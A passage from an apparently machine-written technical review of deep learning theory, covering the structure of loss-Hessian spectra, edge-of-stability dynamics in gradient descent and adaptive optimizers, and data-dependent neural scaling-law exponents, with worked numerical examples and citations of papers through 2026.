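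Many eigenvalues are near zero because many combinations of weights give the same function. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann made this exact for linear networks. Let r be the number of independent input directions, K the number of outputs, and q the smallest of r, K and the hidden widths. They proved that the Gauss–Newton part has exactly

q(r + K − q)

nonzero eigenvalues, provided that every weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows. With 784 independent inputs, one hidden layer of 256 units and 10 outputs, the count is 7,840 out of 203,264. The whole network computes a single 10 × 784 matrix, which has 7,840 entries, so the other directions only rearrange the weights without changing the function to first order.

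This count is strictly universal because it depends on the data only through r. In nonlinear networks, the remaining eigenvalues are tiny instead of zero. For a small ReLU network, keeping only as many eigenvalues as the linear theory predicts to be nonzero reproduced the full Hessian with an error of 0.002 percent.

### Why the outliers follow the classes

For a classifier, the matrix JᵀAJ is a weighted average of products ggᵀ. There is one gradient g for each example and possible label, and its product is weighted by the probability the network gives that label. Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, observed that the gradients' means are not subtracted before averaging, and that these means produce the outlier eigenvalues.

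If gradients g have mean m, the average of ggᵀ is mmᵀ plus their covariance. A mean of length 2, with variance 0.01 in every direction, gives one eigenvalue of 4.01 and leaves all the others at 0.01. Two equally common classes with the same variance and perpendicular means of length 2 give two outliers at 2.01. If the angle between the means has a cosine of 0.8, the outliers move to 3.61 and 0.41. The number of outliers therefore depends on the number of classes, and their sizes depend on how the class means are arranged.

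For C classes, Papyan split the gradients into three levels:

- The mean for each true class gives up to C large outliers.
- The differences between the possible labels within each true class give about C² smaller ones.
- The scatter of individual examples around these averages gives the main bulk of the Gauss–Newton part.

Papyan tested this on three architectures, three datasets and 20 training-set sizes, and on two larger networks trained on ImageNet. The class means closely predicted the top C eigenvalues without an eigenvalue calculation on the full matrix. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) separated one still larger outlier, which comes from the mean over all classes. To check each cause, Papyan subtracted it, and the corresponding part of the spectrum disappeared.

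The pattern develops with training. Early on, the gradients in the ImageNet networks grouped by possible label, regrouping by true class only after about 10 to 18 passes through the data. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) also reports fewer and smaller outliers, or none, at the start of training and in networks trained to guess at random. The outliers thus depend on whether the network has learned to separate the classes, not just on the number of labels in the dataset.

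*Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning* (2024) proves a version of this for a simplified deep linear model in which the features of each example are free variables. At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian of a single layer has K² equal nonzero eigenvalues for K classes, and the class means of the features determine their eigenvectors.

### Blocks of weights

The Hessian is also typically nearly block-diagonal. When the weights are grouped by the unit they feed into, the entries within each group are much larger than those linking different groups. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026) reports that this structure also develops in transformers during training, and uses it to explain why Adam works well on them.

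In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced much of the pattern to the number of classes. For a linear classifier that gives each of C classes a probability of about 1/C, the cross-entropy Hessian block for one class is proportional to (1/C)(1 − 1/C), and a block linking two classes is proportional to 1/C². The ratio of the second to the first is 1/(C − 1), which is 0.11 for ten classes and about 0.00003 for the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. In networks with one hidden layer, the corresponding ratio for the hidden weights shrinks more slowly, as 1/√C. The proofs cover linear and one-hidden-layer networks with random initial weights and normally distributed data.

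Small blocks can still have a large combined effect. In the linear example, adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the C − 1 small blocks in each row exactly cancel the large one. Dong and colleagues also note that a matrix's layout can change without changing its eigenvalues, so the block pattern and the spectrum are separate regularities.

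### Negative curvature in language models

Large language models never predict every next token with certainty, so the residual part is unlikely to vanish. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, measured curvature at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. They rescaled the Hessian to account for AdamW, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. Negative eigenvalues persisted throughout training, but after the initial warmup the most negative one had at most about a tenth the magnitude of the largest positive one.

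Such small negative eigenvalues are hard to measure accurately, because running the Lanczos method on a single batch of data tends to overstate negative curvature. For example, if one batch has a Hessian with rows (3, 0) and (0, −1), and another has a Hessian with rows (−1, 0) and (0, 3), each has an eigenvalue of −1, but their average has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no negative eigenvalue. Cai and colleagues instead used a method that draws on many batches.

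*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model and found very large negative eigenvalues. The estimate used only ten Lanczos steps on short passages of encyclopedia text, and the model's training data are not public, so it is weak evidence about the curvature of OpenAI's training loss.

### Class proportions and sharpness

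A theorem from July 2026 describes how data affect sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, studied linear networks with L layers and squared error, using only the Gauss–Newton part. They assumed whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, and balanced layers, which share the same nonzero singular values σ. The eigenvalues are then

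λᵢⱼ = s Σ_ℓ σᵢ^(2(L−ℓ)) σⱼ^(2(ℓ−1)), with ℓ running from 1 to L,

where s is the average squared input in any direction. For two layers this is s(σᵢ² + σⱼ²), which gives 2 for the network with both weights equal to 1.

The paper concludes that at most (smallest width)² eigenvalues are nonzero, or 100 for a network with ten outputs and wider layers elsewhere. This count is too low because it omits pairs in which only one singular value is zero, each of which still contributes sσ^(2(L−1)). Including these pairs gives 7,840 for 784 independent inputs, which matches the 2021 formula.

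The error does not affect the result about sharpness. If the network fits its labels exactly and α is the share of examples in the most common class, the largest eigenvalue is

λ_max = L s^(1/L) α^(1−1/L).

For four layers and s = 1, the sharpness is 0.71 when ten classes are equally common and 2.38 when half the examples belong to one class. It does not depend on the number of examples, although earlier experiments by Jeremy Cohen and co-authors found that sharpness increased with more examples. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto suggest that the optimizer's behavior may explain the difference.

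They then dropped the assumptions one at a time on small image datasets. Sharpness still rose with the share of the largest class when the layers started unbalanced or the network had a nonlinear activation function. With ordinary, unwhitened images, sharpness no longer varied consistently with class proportions. Neighboring pixels are strongly correlated, so a few input directions hold most of the variation. For such inputs and balanced layers, the theory gives only a range for the sharpness, whose upper end is L times its lower end. The labels alone therefore do not determine the sharpness of a network trained on real images.

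### Gaps between neighboring eigenvalues

Nicholas Baskerville, Diego Granziol and Jonathan Keating reported in 2021 that, in several small networks on different datasets, the gaps between neighboring Hessian eigenvalues follow the same random-matrix law as the gaps in weight matrices. The law can hold only among distinct eigenvalues, since the thousands that are exactly zero have no gaps between them.

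The result supports using random-matrix methods on the Hessian, but it doesn't show which random matrix to use, because many kinds have the same gap law. A model can therefore match the gaps without correctly predicting the density of the bulk. Earlier theorists had often modeled the spectrum of the residual part as a semicircle, but in one VGG11 network, Papyan found that the density fell roughly as a power of the eigenvalue's size, with an exponent of about −2.7.

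### Class structure without individual features

The spectrum does contain some information about performance. For a simple linear classifier, Papyan proved that the size of the outliers relative to the bulk predicts the rate of misclassification. In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026), Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between training and test loss that depends on the complete Hessian spectrum. They argue that neither the largest eigenvalue nor the sum of the eigenvalues is enough. Both results concern averages over examples.

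Like the singular values of a weight matrix, the Hessian's eigenvalues do not identify the features behind a network's performance. For example, a linear network might have two hidden units, one responding to the first pixel of an image and the other to the second. If the hidden layer is rotated by 45 degrees and the next layer undoes the rotation, one unit responds to the sum of the pixels and the other to their difference. The units now represent different features, but the network computes the same function and its Hessian has exactly the same eigenvalues.

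Networks that compute different functions can also have similar outlier eigenvalues. One classifier might recognize cows by their shape and another by the grass around them. They would classify a cow on a beach differently, but if both separate the same ten classes, both should have about ten large eigenvalues.

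## The edge of stability in gradient descent

When gradient descent uses all of the training data at every step, a network's sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of its loss Hessian) usually rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then stays near that value. Researchers have measured this pattern in many architectures and tasks. Theorists can largely explain why the sharpness stops rising, but not why it rises in realistic networks. The pattern takes a different form with the methods used to train language models, and it sometimes doesn't hold for them.

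### The threshold on a quadratic loss

For a single weight x with loss ½ax², the slope is ax. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces x with

x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature a must be positive and below 2/η.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature threshold is 200. At a curvature of 190, the factor is −0.9, so the weight jumps to the other side of the minimum at every step and the error shrinks by 10 percent. At 210, the factor is −1.1 and the error grows by 10 percent a step, so after 50 steps it is 117 times as large.

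With many weights, a quadratic loss splits into independent directions, one for each eigenvector of the Hessian. Gradient descent diverges if the curvature along any one of these directions exceeds 2/η. A network's loss is only approximately quadratic around any point, so this theorem does not determine what happens once the sharpness passes 2/η.

### The discovery

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness of networks throughout training. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of 200 units, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 2/600. Its sharpness dipped briefly and then kept rising until the network classified 99 percent of the training images correctly. They named this rise progressive sharpening.

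With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness of the same network reached the threshold of 200. The weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. But training did not diverge, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. The loss rose and fell from step to step but decreased over longer periods.

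Two further experiments linked the plateau to the threshold. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold. They also added momentum, which carries a fraction m of the previous step into the next one. On a quadratic, momentum raises the threshold to (2 + 2m)/η, or 380 for m = 0.9 and η = 0.01. The sharpness leveled off at the corresponding threshold for each value of m they tried.

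The plateau appeared across architectures and tasks, and with both squared error and cross-entropy. How far the sharpness would rise without a threshold varies much more. In a VGG image network trained with almost infinitesimal steps, it rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so any learning rate above about 0.0009 would have brought that network to the edge of stability. The rise was smaller in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks. In the kernel regime, the Hessian hardly changes, so there is no progressive sharpening. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training, when the network's predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

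### Why the sharpness stops rising

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) traced the plateau to the third-order term in the Taylor expansion of the loss. Suppose the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction, by a distance x on either side of a valley floor. The oscillation adds about ½Sx² to the loss, where S is the sharpness. Gradient descent lowers the loss, so it also pushes the weights toward places where S is smaller. A quadratic approximation leaves out this push because it treats S as constant.

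Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. To a good approximation,

x_{t+1} = −(1 + ηy_t) x_t

y_{t+1} = y_t + η(α − βx_t²/2).

Here α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly ordinary gradient descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of ∇S. With η = 0.01, α = 10 and β = 2,000, the cycle runs as follows:

1. While x is tiny, the sharpness rises by 0.1 a step.
2. Above 200, the oscillation grows. At a sharpness of 205 it grows by 5 percent a step.
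3. Once x exceeds √(2α/β), which is 0.1, the sharpness starts to fall. At x = 0.2 it falls by 0.3 a step.
4. Below 200, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again.

After a change of variables, these are the equations that ecologists use for populations of predators and prey.

Averaged over many cycles, gradient descent behaves as if it were minimizing the loss under the constraint S ≤ 2/η. Damian and colleagues proved that it stays close to this constrained path for a limited number of steps. They assumed, among other things, that progressive sharpening occurs and that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold.

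The theory also has to explain why the final sharpness is so close to 2/η, since in many simpler problems gradient descent does not diverge when the sharpness is large, but the final sharpness is well below the threshold. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function that reproduces the small gap and proves why the gap arises for starting points in a large region.

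### Central flows

Averaging out the oscillations leaves a smooth path, which Cohen, Damian and co-authors named the central flow in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024). With one direction at the edge, the path follows

dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the variance of the oscillation and t counts steps. Below the threshold, σ² is zero and the weights simply move downhill. At the threshold, σ² takes the value that holds the sharpness constant. That value is 2α/β, the same x² at which the two earlier equations balance.

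A central flow predicts a whole training trajectory, which is harder than predicting one plateau. Cohen, Damian and co-authors computed the flows numerically and found that they accurately predicted the long-term paths of real networks. The computation is feasible only for small networks and datasets. The flows become less accurate at large learning rates, are more accurate with squared error than with cross-entropy, and may fail for networks with ReLU units.

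The original derivation of the central flow was heuristic. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, found a limit in which the central flow emerges from gradient descent. The loss is g + εh, where g forms a steep valley, h slopes gently along its floor and ε is small. Gradient descent then oscillates from one step to the next, while self-stabilization cycles take about 1/√ε steps and movement along the valley takes about 1/ε steps. If ε is 0.0001, these times are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε shrinks, the three timescales grow further apart and the slowest motion follows the central flow.

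Berthier also extended the equations to several eigenvalues at the edge, a case that Damian and colleagues had left open. The derivation is not a proof, because it assumes that the limiting path exists and stays within the stable part of the valley. Berthier notes artificial examples in which the second assumption fails.

### Why the sharpness rises in the first place

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know why progressive sharpening occurs. Theorists have since proved that it occurs in a two-layer network, but the analyses of self-stabilization and the central flow both assume the pressure toward higher sharpness without explaining it.

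Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, argues that gradient descent is forced toward 2/η from any starting point. Let d_k be the change in the weights at step k, and r_k the average curvature along that step, with more weight on its beginning. Then

Σ |d_k|² (2/η − r_k) = 2 × (total fall in loss).

The loss can fall only by a finite amount, so if the sum of the squared step lengths grows without bound, the average of r_k, weighted by squared step length, must approach 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, a fall in loss of 2 and squared step lengths that sum to 1, the average is 196.

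The proof is exact, but it depends on the steps staying large. When gradient descent follows a smooth downhill path, the squared steps add up to only about η times the fall in loss. In the example, that sum is 0.02 and the average curvature is near zero. The theorem shows that a run cannot keep taking large steps without meeting high curvature, but it does not explain why a network's loss becomes sharper as gradient descent lowers it.

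Experiments suggest that the cause lies in the network and its data rather than the optimizer. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimizers, which differed in how they combined past gradients, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to about 1. They rescaled each learning rate by the total weight the optimizer gives to a gradient over time, which is 10 for ordinary momentum with m = 0.9. The sharpness curves then almost coincided until the runs approached the edge. A convolutional network and a vision transformer each had a differently shaped curve. Sharpness before the edge therefore depends on the architecture and very little on the optimizer, although the height of the plateau depends on both the optimizer and the learning rate.

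Lee and Lee also report that progressive sharpening does not always happen, because at low learning rates the sharpness ended below its initial value. But every run lasted 200,000 steps, and at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ that many steps move the weights about as far as two steps at 0.01. Those runs may have stopped during the early dip in sharpness.

### Minibatches and adaptive optimizers

Engineers rarely compute a step from all of the data. With random minibatches, the sharpness settles below 2/η, and smaller batches leave it lower. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain this by adding noise to the self-stabilization equations. The sharpness holds steady when the average x² is 2α/β. Minibatch noise now supplies part of that oscillation, so the sharpness must sit low enough for the rest to shrink. The predicted gap below 2/η is

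ηβv/(4α),

where v is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. With the earlier numbers and v = 20, the sharpness settles at 190. Halving the batch size roughly doubles v and lowers the sharpness to 180, if α and β stay the same. The formula rests on an approximation that treats the fluctuations of x and y as independent, but Liao and colleagues report that it agrees with measurements on three kinds of image network.

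Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano had earlier found that a quantity they call batch sharpness does settle near 2/η under minibatch training. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches.

Adaptive optimizers such as Adam divide each weight's gradient by a scale estimated from past gradients. Their stability depends on the preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2), where P is the diagonal matrix of these scales. If the weights do not interact, a weight with curvature 1,000 and scale 5 has a preconditioned curvature of 200. Momentum also changes the stability threshold, which is 38/η for the averaging form with m = 0.9.

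These corrections do not restore a universal constant. In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained one network on CIFAR-10 with 13 full-batch optimizers at five learning rates each, and divided the measured sharpness by the predicted threshold. The ratio ranged from 0.79 to 21.07. Adam's median ratio was 0.96, while AdaGrad's ratio rose from 1.42 to 21.07 as its learning rate increased tenfold. Even for plain gradient descent, which needs no correction, the ratio went from 0.90 at the lowest learning rate to 1.62 at the highest. Cohen and colleagues' description of the sharpness as "just above" 2/η is therefore more accurate at moderate learning rates than at large ones.

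Lee and Lee propose replacing the largest eigenvalue with the curvature along the step the optimizer takes. This removes most of the differences, but partly because of how they define their new ratio. The ratio equals 1 exactly when a step leaves the loss unchanged, so a value near 1 means only that the loss falls much less than the gradient alone would predict.

### The test in language models

Cai and colleagues designed their study of language models to test whether training runs at the edge of stability. The models were trained with AdamW on random batches, so comparing sharpness directly with 2/η would not answer the question.

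The first obstacle was negative curvature, which makes the quadratic approximation diverge at every learning rate, although the real model trains without trouble. In a direction with curvature −10, for example, a learning rate of 0.01 multiplies the error by 1.1 at each step, and a rate of 0.001 still multiplies it by 1.01. Cai and colleagues call this situation the edge of convexity, provided that the most negative eigenvalue is small in magnitude compared with the largest positive one, as it was in their runs after warmup.

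They then defined the edge of stability using a critical learning rate instead of the number 2. To find this rate, they took the quadratic approximation at a checkpoint, kept only the directions of positive curvature, and applied the optimizer with random batches. The critical rate is the largest one at which the average squared distance from the starting point stays bounded. Training is at the edge when its learning rate is close to the critical rate. For plain gradient descent on all the data, the critical rate is 2 divided by the sharpness, as before.

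Separating the positive directions is impractical for a large model, so the test uses a simulation:

1. Estimate the most negative eigenvalue from many batches, and add a penalty just strong enough to cancel it.
2. Replace each batch's loss with its quadratic approximation at the checkpoint.
3. Run the optimizer on these approximations for 25 or 50 steps, at a range of learning rates around the real one, with the same batches each time.
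4. Find the lowest rate at which the weights run away. Training counts as being at the edge if this rate is within 10 percent of the real one.

At many checkpoints, the stability boundary was close to the learning rate used in training. In one example, the approximation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times that rate and diverged at 1.2 times. Cai and colleagues proved an error bound for an idealized version of the test that averages over batches, but in practice they ran one simulation at each rate.

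The edge was common but not universal. It depended on two settings:

- **Learning rate.** After engineers lower the learning rate, as they usually do late in training, a model can leave the edge. It sometimes returned after a small cut, but not after a large one. At a very high peak rate of 0.04, the critical rate was only about a tenth of the real one, so training ran far beyond the edge, and the final loss was worse.
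- **Batch size.** Runs with batches of 512 or 1,024 spent much of training at the edge. Below a certain batch size, the simulations stayed stable after the early phase at every rate tested. Across five text datasets, this threshold tended to be higher where larger batches could be used without harming the final loss. The runs with smaller batches also had lower learning rates, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of batch size.

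Adam's scales are very small for the weights of rare tokens, so a single rare token in a batch can dominate the measured curvature. Cai and colleagues used a small vocabulary and removed text with rare tokens from the measurement batches, so their results describe curvature on common text.

### Effects on what a network learns

The edge of stability would matter beyond optimization if stability were linked to performance on new data. Researchers have long suspected that flatter solutions generalize better, but Tuci and colleagues point to known counterexamples in both directions. Their generalization bound depends on the whole Hessian spectrum and starts from the observation that an optimizer at the edge may keep moving over a set of weights instead of settling at one point. This set can be a fractal, with a dimension lower than the number of parameters.

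They measure this with a "sharpness dimension", modeled on the Lyapunov dimension from chaos theory. A two-dimensional system that stretches one direction by 10 percent a step and shrinks the other by 20 percent has Lyapunov dimension 1 + ln(1.1)/|ln(0.8)|, or about 1.43. A lower sharpness dimension gives a tighter bound on the largest gap between training and test loss anywhere in the set. The bound helps explain why training at the edge need not harm generalization, but it does not show that the edge improves it.

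More direct evidence comes from Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. When the sharpness reached 2/η, they split the run in two. One copy kept the learning rate of 0.01 and stayed at the edge, while the other halved it, which raised the threshold from 200 to 400 and took the network off the edge for a while. They compared the copies after equal amounts of training, measured as learning rate times steps, on four groups of 50 pictures:

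| Group | How they chose or made it | Loss fell faster |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Close to the average picture of its class | Off the edge |
| Ambiguous | Similar pictures split evenly between the classes | Off the edge |
| Exaggerated | Typical pictures pushed away from the other class | At the edge |
| Mislabeled | Typical pictures with the wrong label | At the edge |

These results are medians over five runs with squared error. A group benefited from the edge of stability if its gradient pointed along the sharpest direction and stayed large. When Kwag and colleagues pushed the exaggerated pictures equally far in random directions, their gradients no longer lined up and the advantage largely disappeared. With cross-entropy, the gradients of confidently classified pictures shrink, and only the mislabeled group benefited.

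The same tendency appeared more weakly in unaltered pictures. Before the edge, a picture's distance from its class average had a rank correlation of −0.11 with how closely its gradient aligned with the sharpest direction. The correlation rose to 0.39 at the edge and turned negative later in training.

The effect also weakened as tasks became more realistic. On small ImageNet pictures with two or three classes, the exaggerated group still benefited from the edge, but with five or ten classes, every group learned faster off the edge, probably because several sharp directions then compete.

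Kwag and colleagues found signs of an effect on test behavior in a harder task, telling cats from dogs. When ambiguous pictures dominated the sharpest direction, the copy at the edge was more robust to small, deliberately misleading changes to ambiguous test pictures. The other copy was more robust to these changes when exaggerated pictures dominated. Each comparison comes from a single run.

It is less clear whether the edge creates new features. In a toy task with two-dimensional inputs and eight exaggerated examples, two of the network's 50 hidden units came to respond to most of the exaggerated examples and almost nothing else. Both were already selective before the network reached the edge, and one had been selective since initialization.

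## Scaling exponents predicted from data

The test loss of a neural network usually falls as a power law in the amount of training data. Early experiments suggested that the exponent depends on the task and hardly at all on the architecture. Theorists have since derived the exponent from properties of the data, first for models with fixed features and, in 2026, for small language models. Because the exponent changes with the dataset, it is universal at most across architectures, and the theory predicts this only within a class of deep networks.

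### The parts of a scaling law

A neural scaling law for data has the form

L(D) = L₀ + A D^(−α),

where L is the test loss and D is the number of training examples or tokens. The irreducible loss L₀ remains however much data the network gets, for instance because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The rest is the reducible loss. The scaling exponent α determines how fast it falls, and the scaling coefficient A multiplies it by a constant. Similar laws describe how loss falls with model size and computation.

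Suppose L₀ is 1.5, A is 10 and α is 0.1. With 10 billion tokens, the reducible loss is 1 and the total loss is 2.5. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times as much data, which is 1,024 times here but only 4 times if α is 0.5. With α at 0.1, halving A would have the same effect as multiplying the data by 1,024, so a change that doesn't affect the exponent can still be very valuable.

Ignoring the irreducible loss L₀ also makes the measured α too small. In the example, ten times more data lowers the total loss from 2.5 to 2.29, so fitting a power law to the total without subtracting L₀ would give an exponent of about 0.04 instead of 0.1.

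### Early measurements

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on progressively larger parts of several datasets and used the best model size for each part:

| Task | Networks | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | Two kinds of recurrent network | 0.066 for both |
| Predicting characters | One recurrent network, two optimizers | 0.094 and 0.095 |
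| Translating German to English | One recurrent network with attention | 0.13 |
| Recognizing speech | Two different designs | 0.30 for both |
| Classifying photographs | Residual networks | 0.31 |

Better architectures and optimizers shifted the curves without changing their slopes. In the character models, switching to Adam lowered the loss by about 5 percent, which at that slope would otherwise take about 1.7 times as much data. Theory at the time mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, far above most of the measured values.

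Some of the differences between tasks may come from the way Hestness and colleagues measured error. The exponent for photographs is 0.31 when a prediction counts as correct only if the network's first choice is correct, but 0.49 for the same networks when any of their top five choices may be correct.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found similar regularities in transformers. Loss fell with an exponent of about 0.095 in training tokens and 0.076 in parameters, and the shape of the network mattered little. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. On kinds of text the models had not trained on, loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but fell as the loss on the training distribution fell. The fits include no irreducible loss, so the exponents describe the range measured and may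 not hold far beyond it.

These results led to the view that the task sets the slope and the architecture only shifts the curve. Both teams compared only a few designs, and later experiments have found architectures and optimizers that change the slope.

### A power law from what remains unlearned

In a model with fixed features, a power law can arise from simple addition. Such a model learns the independent components of its target in order of their kernel eigenvalues, largest first. Suppose that component i adds i^(−(1+a)) to the loss until the model learns it, and that D examples are enough to learn the D largest components. The remaining loss is the sum of the tail:

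Σ_{i>D} i^(−(1+a)) ≈ ∫_D^∞ x^(−(1+a)) dx = D^(−a)/a.

The scaling exponent is therefore a. If a is 0.25, the remaining loss is 0.4 after 10,000 examples and 0.2 after 160,000.

Real examples do not teach a model exactly one component each. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, derived the same exponent without this simplification, using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that lacks a general proof. Their result has these assumptions:

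- The features are fixed and the model is linear in its weights, as in the kernel regime.
- The kernel's eigenvalues fall as i^(−(1+a)).
- The target is a random combination of the same features, so each component's share of the target is proportional to its eigenvalue.
- The labels contain no noise, and training continues until the model reaches its lowest possible training loss.

The exponent for the number of features is also a when data are plentiful.

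Noisy labels make the curve shallower. Estimating one component from D noisy examples adds an error of about 1/D, so learning k components adds about k/D, and the unlearned components add about k^(−a). These two errors are equal when k = D^(1/(1+a)), which gives a loss of order D^(−a/(1+a)). If a = 0.25, the exponent drops from 0.25 to 0.2, and halving the loss takes 32 times as much data instead of 16.

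Bi and Calhoun (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, state this noisy result in a more general form, which goes back to a 2007 theorem on kernel regression. They add that an invertible linear change to the features doesn't change the exponent, provided it stretches every direction by a factor between two fixed positive limits. This is a narrow kind of universality, since it covers changes that preserve the rate at which the eigenvalues fall. Bi and Calhoun also extend the formula to transformers that learn features, but only by assuming that this rate stays stable during training, and explaining why it should is the hard part of the problem.

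Even with fixed features, the exponent depends on the architecture as well as the data, because the architecture determines the kernel. Favero's work on convolutional networks illustrates this.

### The dimension of the data

The eigenvalues may fall as a power law because of the geometry of the data. A small color photograph is thousands of numbers, but most combinations of them look like static. Bahri and colleagues treat realistic inputs as points on a smooth surface, or manifold, whose dimension d is much smaller than the number of pixels.

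If D training examples lie at random on such a surface, the typical distance from a new input to the nearest example is proportional to D^(−1/d). Halving this distance takes 4 times as many examples when d is 2, but about a million times as many when d is 20. A network that interpolates linearly between examples makes an error proportional to the square of the distance. The squared error is proportional to the fourth power, so the loss falls as

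D^(−4/d).

For d = 20, the exponent is 0.2. *Precision Machine Learning* applies the same argument to model size. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, and more parameters allow smaller pieces.

Bahri and colleagues proved only that the loss falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d) if the target, the network and the loss function all have bounded slopes. The larger exponent, 4/d, is an estimate for smoother functions. It is consistent with the kernel derivation, because theorems give a minimum rate at which the eigenvalues of a smooth kernel on a d-dimensional surface fall, and the eigenvalues of typical kernels fall at close to that rate.

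The estimate worked well when Bahri and colleagues trained networks to imitate another network, a setup that let them choose the dimension of the inputs. The relationship was less clear on standard image datasets. When they merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures, into fewer, broader ones, the exponent stayed the same, but it changed considerably when they added noise to the pictures in CIFAR-10. They suggest that networks mostly learn the structure of the pictures rather than anything specific to the labels, although the slope of an average loss is only indirect evidence about the features networks learn.

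### Exponents that always equal one

Bahri and colleagues call the exponents described so far resolution-limited, because more data or parameters let the model resolve finer detail. They contrast these with variance-limited exponents, which equal 1 for any dataset and architecture that meet some smoothness conditions.

When a small model is trained on a very large dataset of size D, its weights differ from those it would learn from unlimited data by random amounts of order 1/√D. The loss is roughly quadratic near a minimum, so these differences raise it by about 1/D. Similarly, when a very wide network is trained on a small dataset, its random initial weights make its predictions vary by about 1/√width, which adds about 1/width to the average loss.

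The measured exponents were close to 1 in experiments with fully connected and convolutional networks, two loss functions and several datasets. The tests of dataset size used models with only about 1,000 parameters, and the tests of width used datasets with only about 100 examples.

This is the most universal result about scaling exponents, but it is also one of the least informative, because it describes only how quickly a model approaches a limit set by something else. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls an exponent of 1 trivial scaling, and points out that trivial and data-dependent exponents apply to the same model at once. For example, a model with 1,000 parameters and a million training examples is limited by its parameters. Adding parameters lowers its loss with an exponent that depends on the data, while adding examples only reduces a small error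 of order 1/D. This may explain why Vyas and colleagues found width exponents far from 1 in networks trained on large datasets, where width was the limiting factor.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the components of a kernel with discrete skills or facts, called quanta. A network either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. If the k-th skill matters for a fraction of examples proportional to k^(−(1+a)), the tail sum is the same as before, and the loss after the network has learned n skills falls as n^(−a).

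If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the exponent for model size is a. If learning a skill requires a fixed number of relevant examples, D examples are enough to learn roughly D^(1/(1+a)) skills, and the exponent for data is a/(1+a).

To test the idea, Michaud and colleagues built a task with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network must determine whether three particular positions in a 100-bit string contain an odd or even number of ones. They set a to 0.4, so the predicted exponents were 0.4 for parameters and 0.29 for data. The average loss of small ReLU networks roughly followed these power laws, while the loss on any single subtask fell abruptly once the network or dataset was large enough.

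The hypothesis fits language data less well. In the Pythia family of language models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it dropped at several. Michaud and colleagues propose that most tokens depend on several skills at once, which is plausible but makes the hypothesis harder to refute. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power-law distribution of subtasks instead of assuming it, and finds that networks should learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

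The skill model also implies that the data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent. Kaplan and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.076, for which the model predicts a data exponent of 0.071, but they measured 0.095. Their fits left out the irreducible loss, which could account for some of the difference.

The theory of a network that acquires new skills gives the same formula, a/(1+a), as kernel regression with noisy labels, where the model's features never change. An observed exponent therefore can't establish which theory, if either, explains how a network learns.

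### Exponents from the statistics of language

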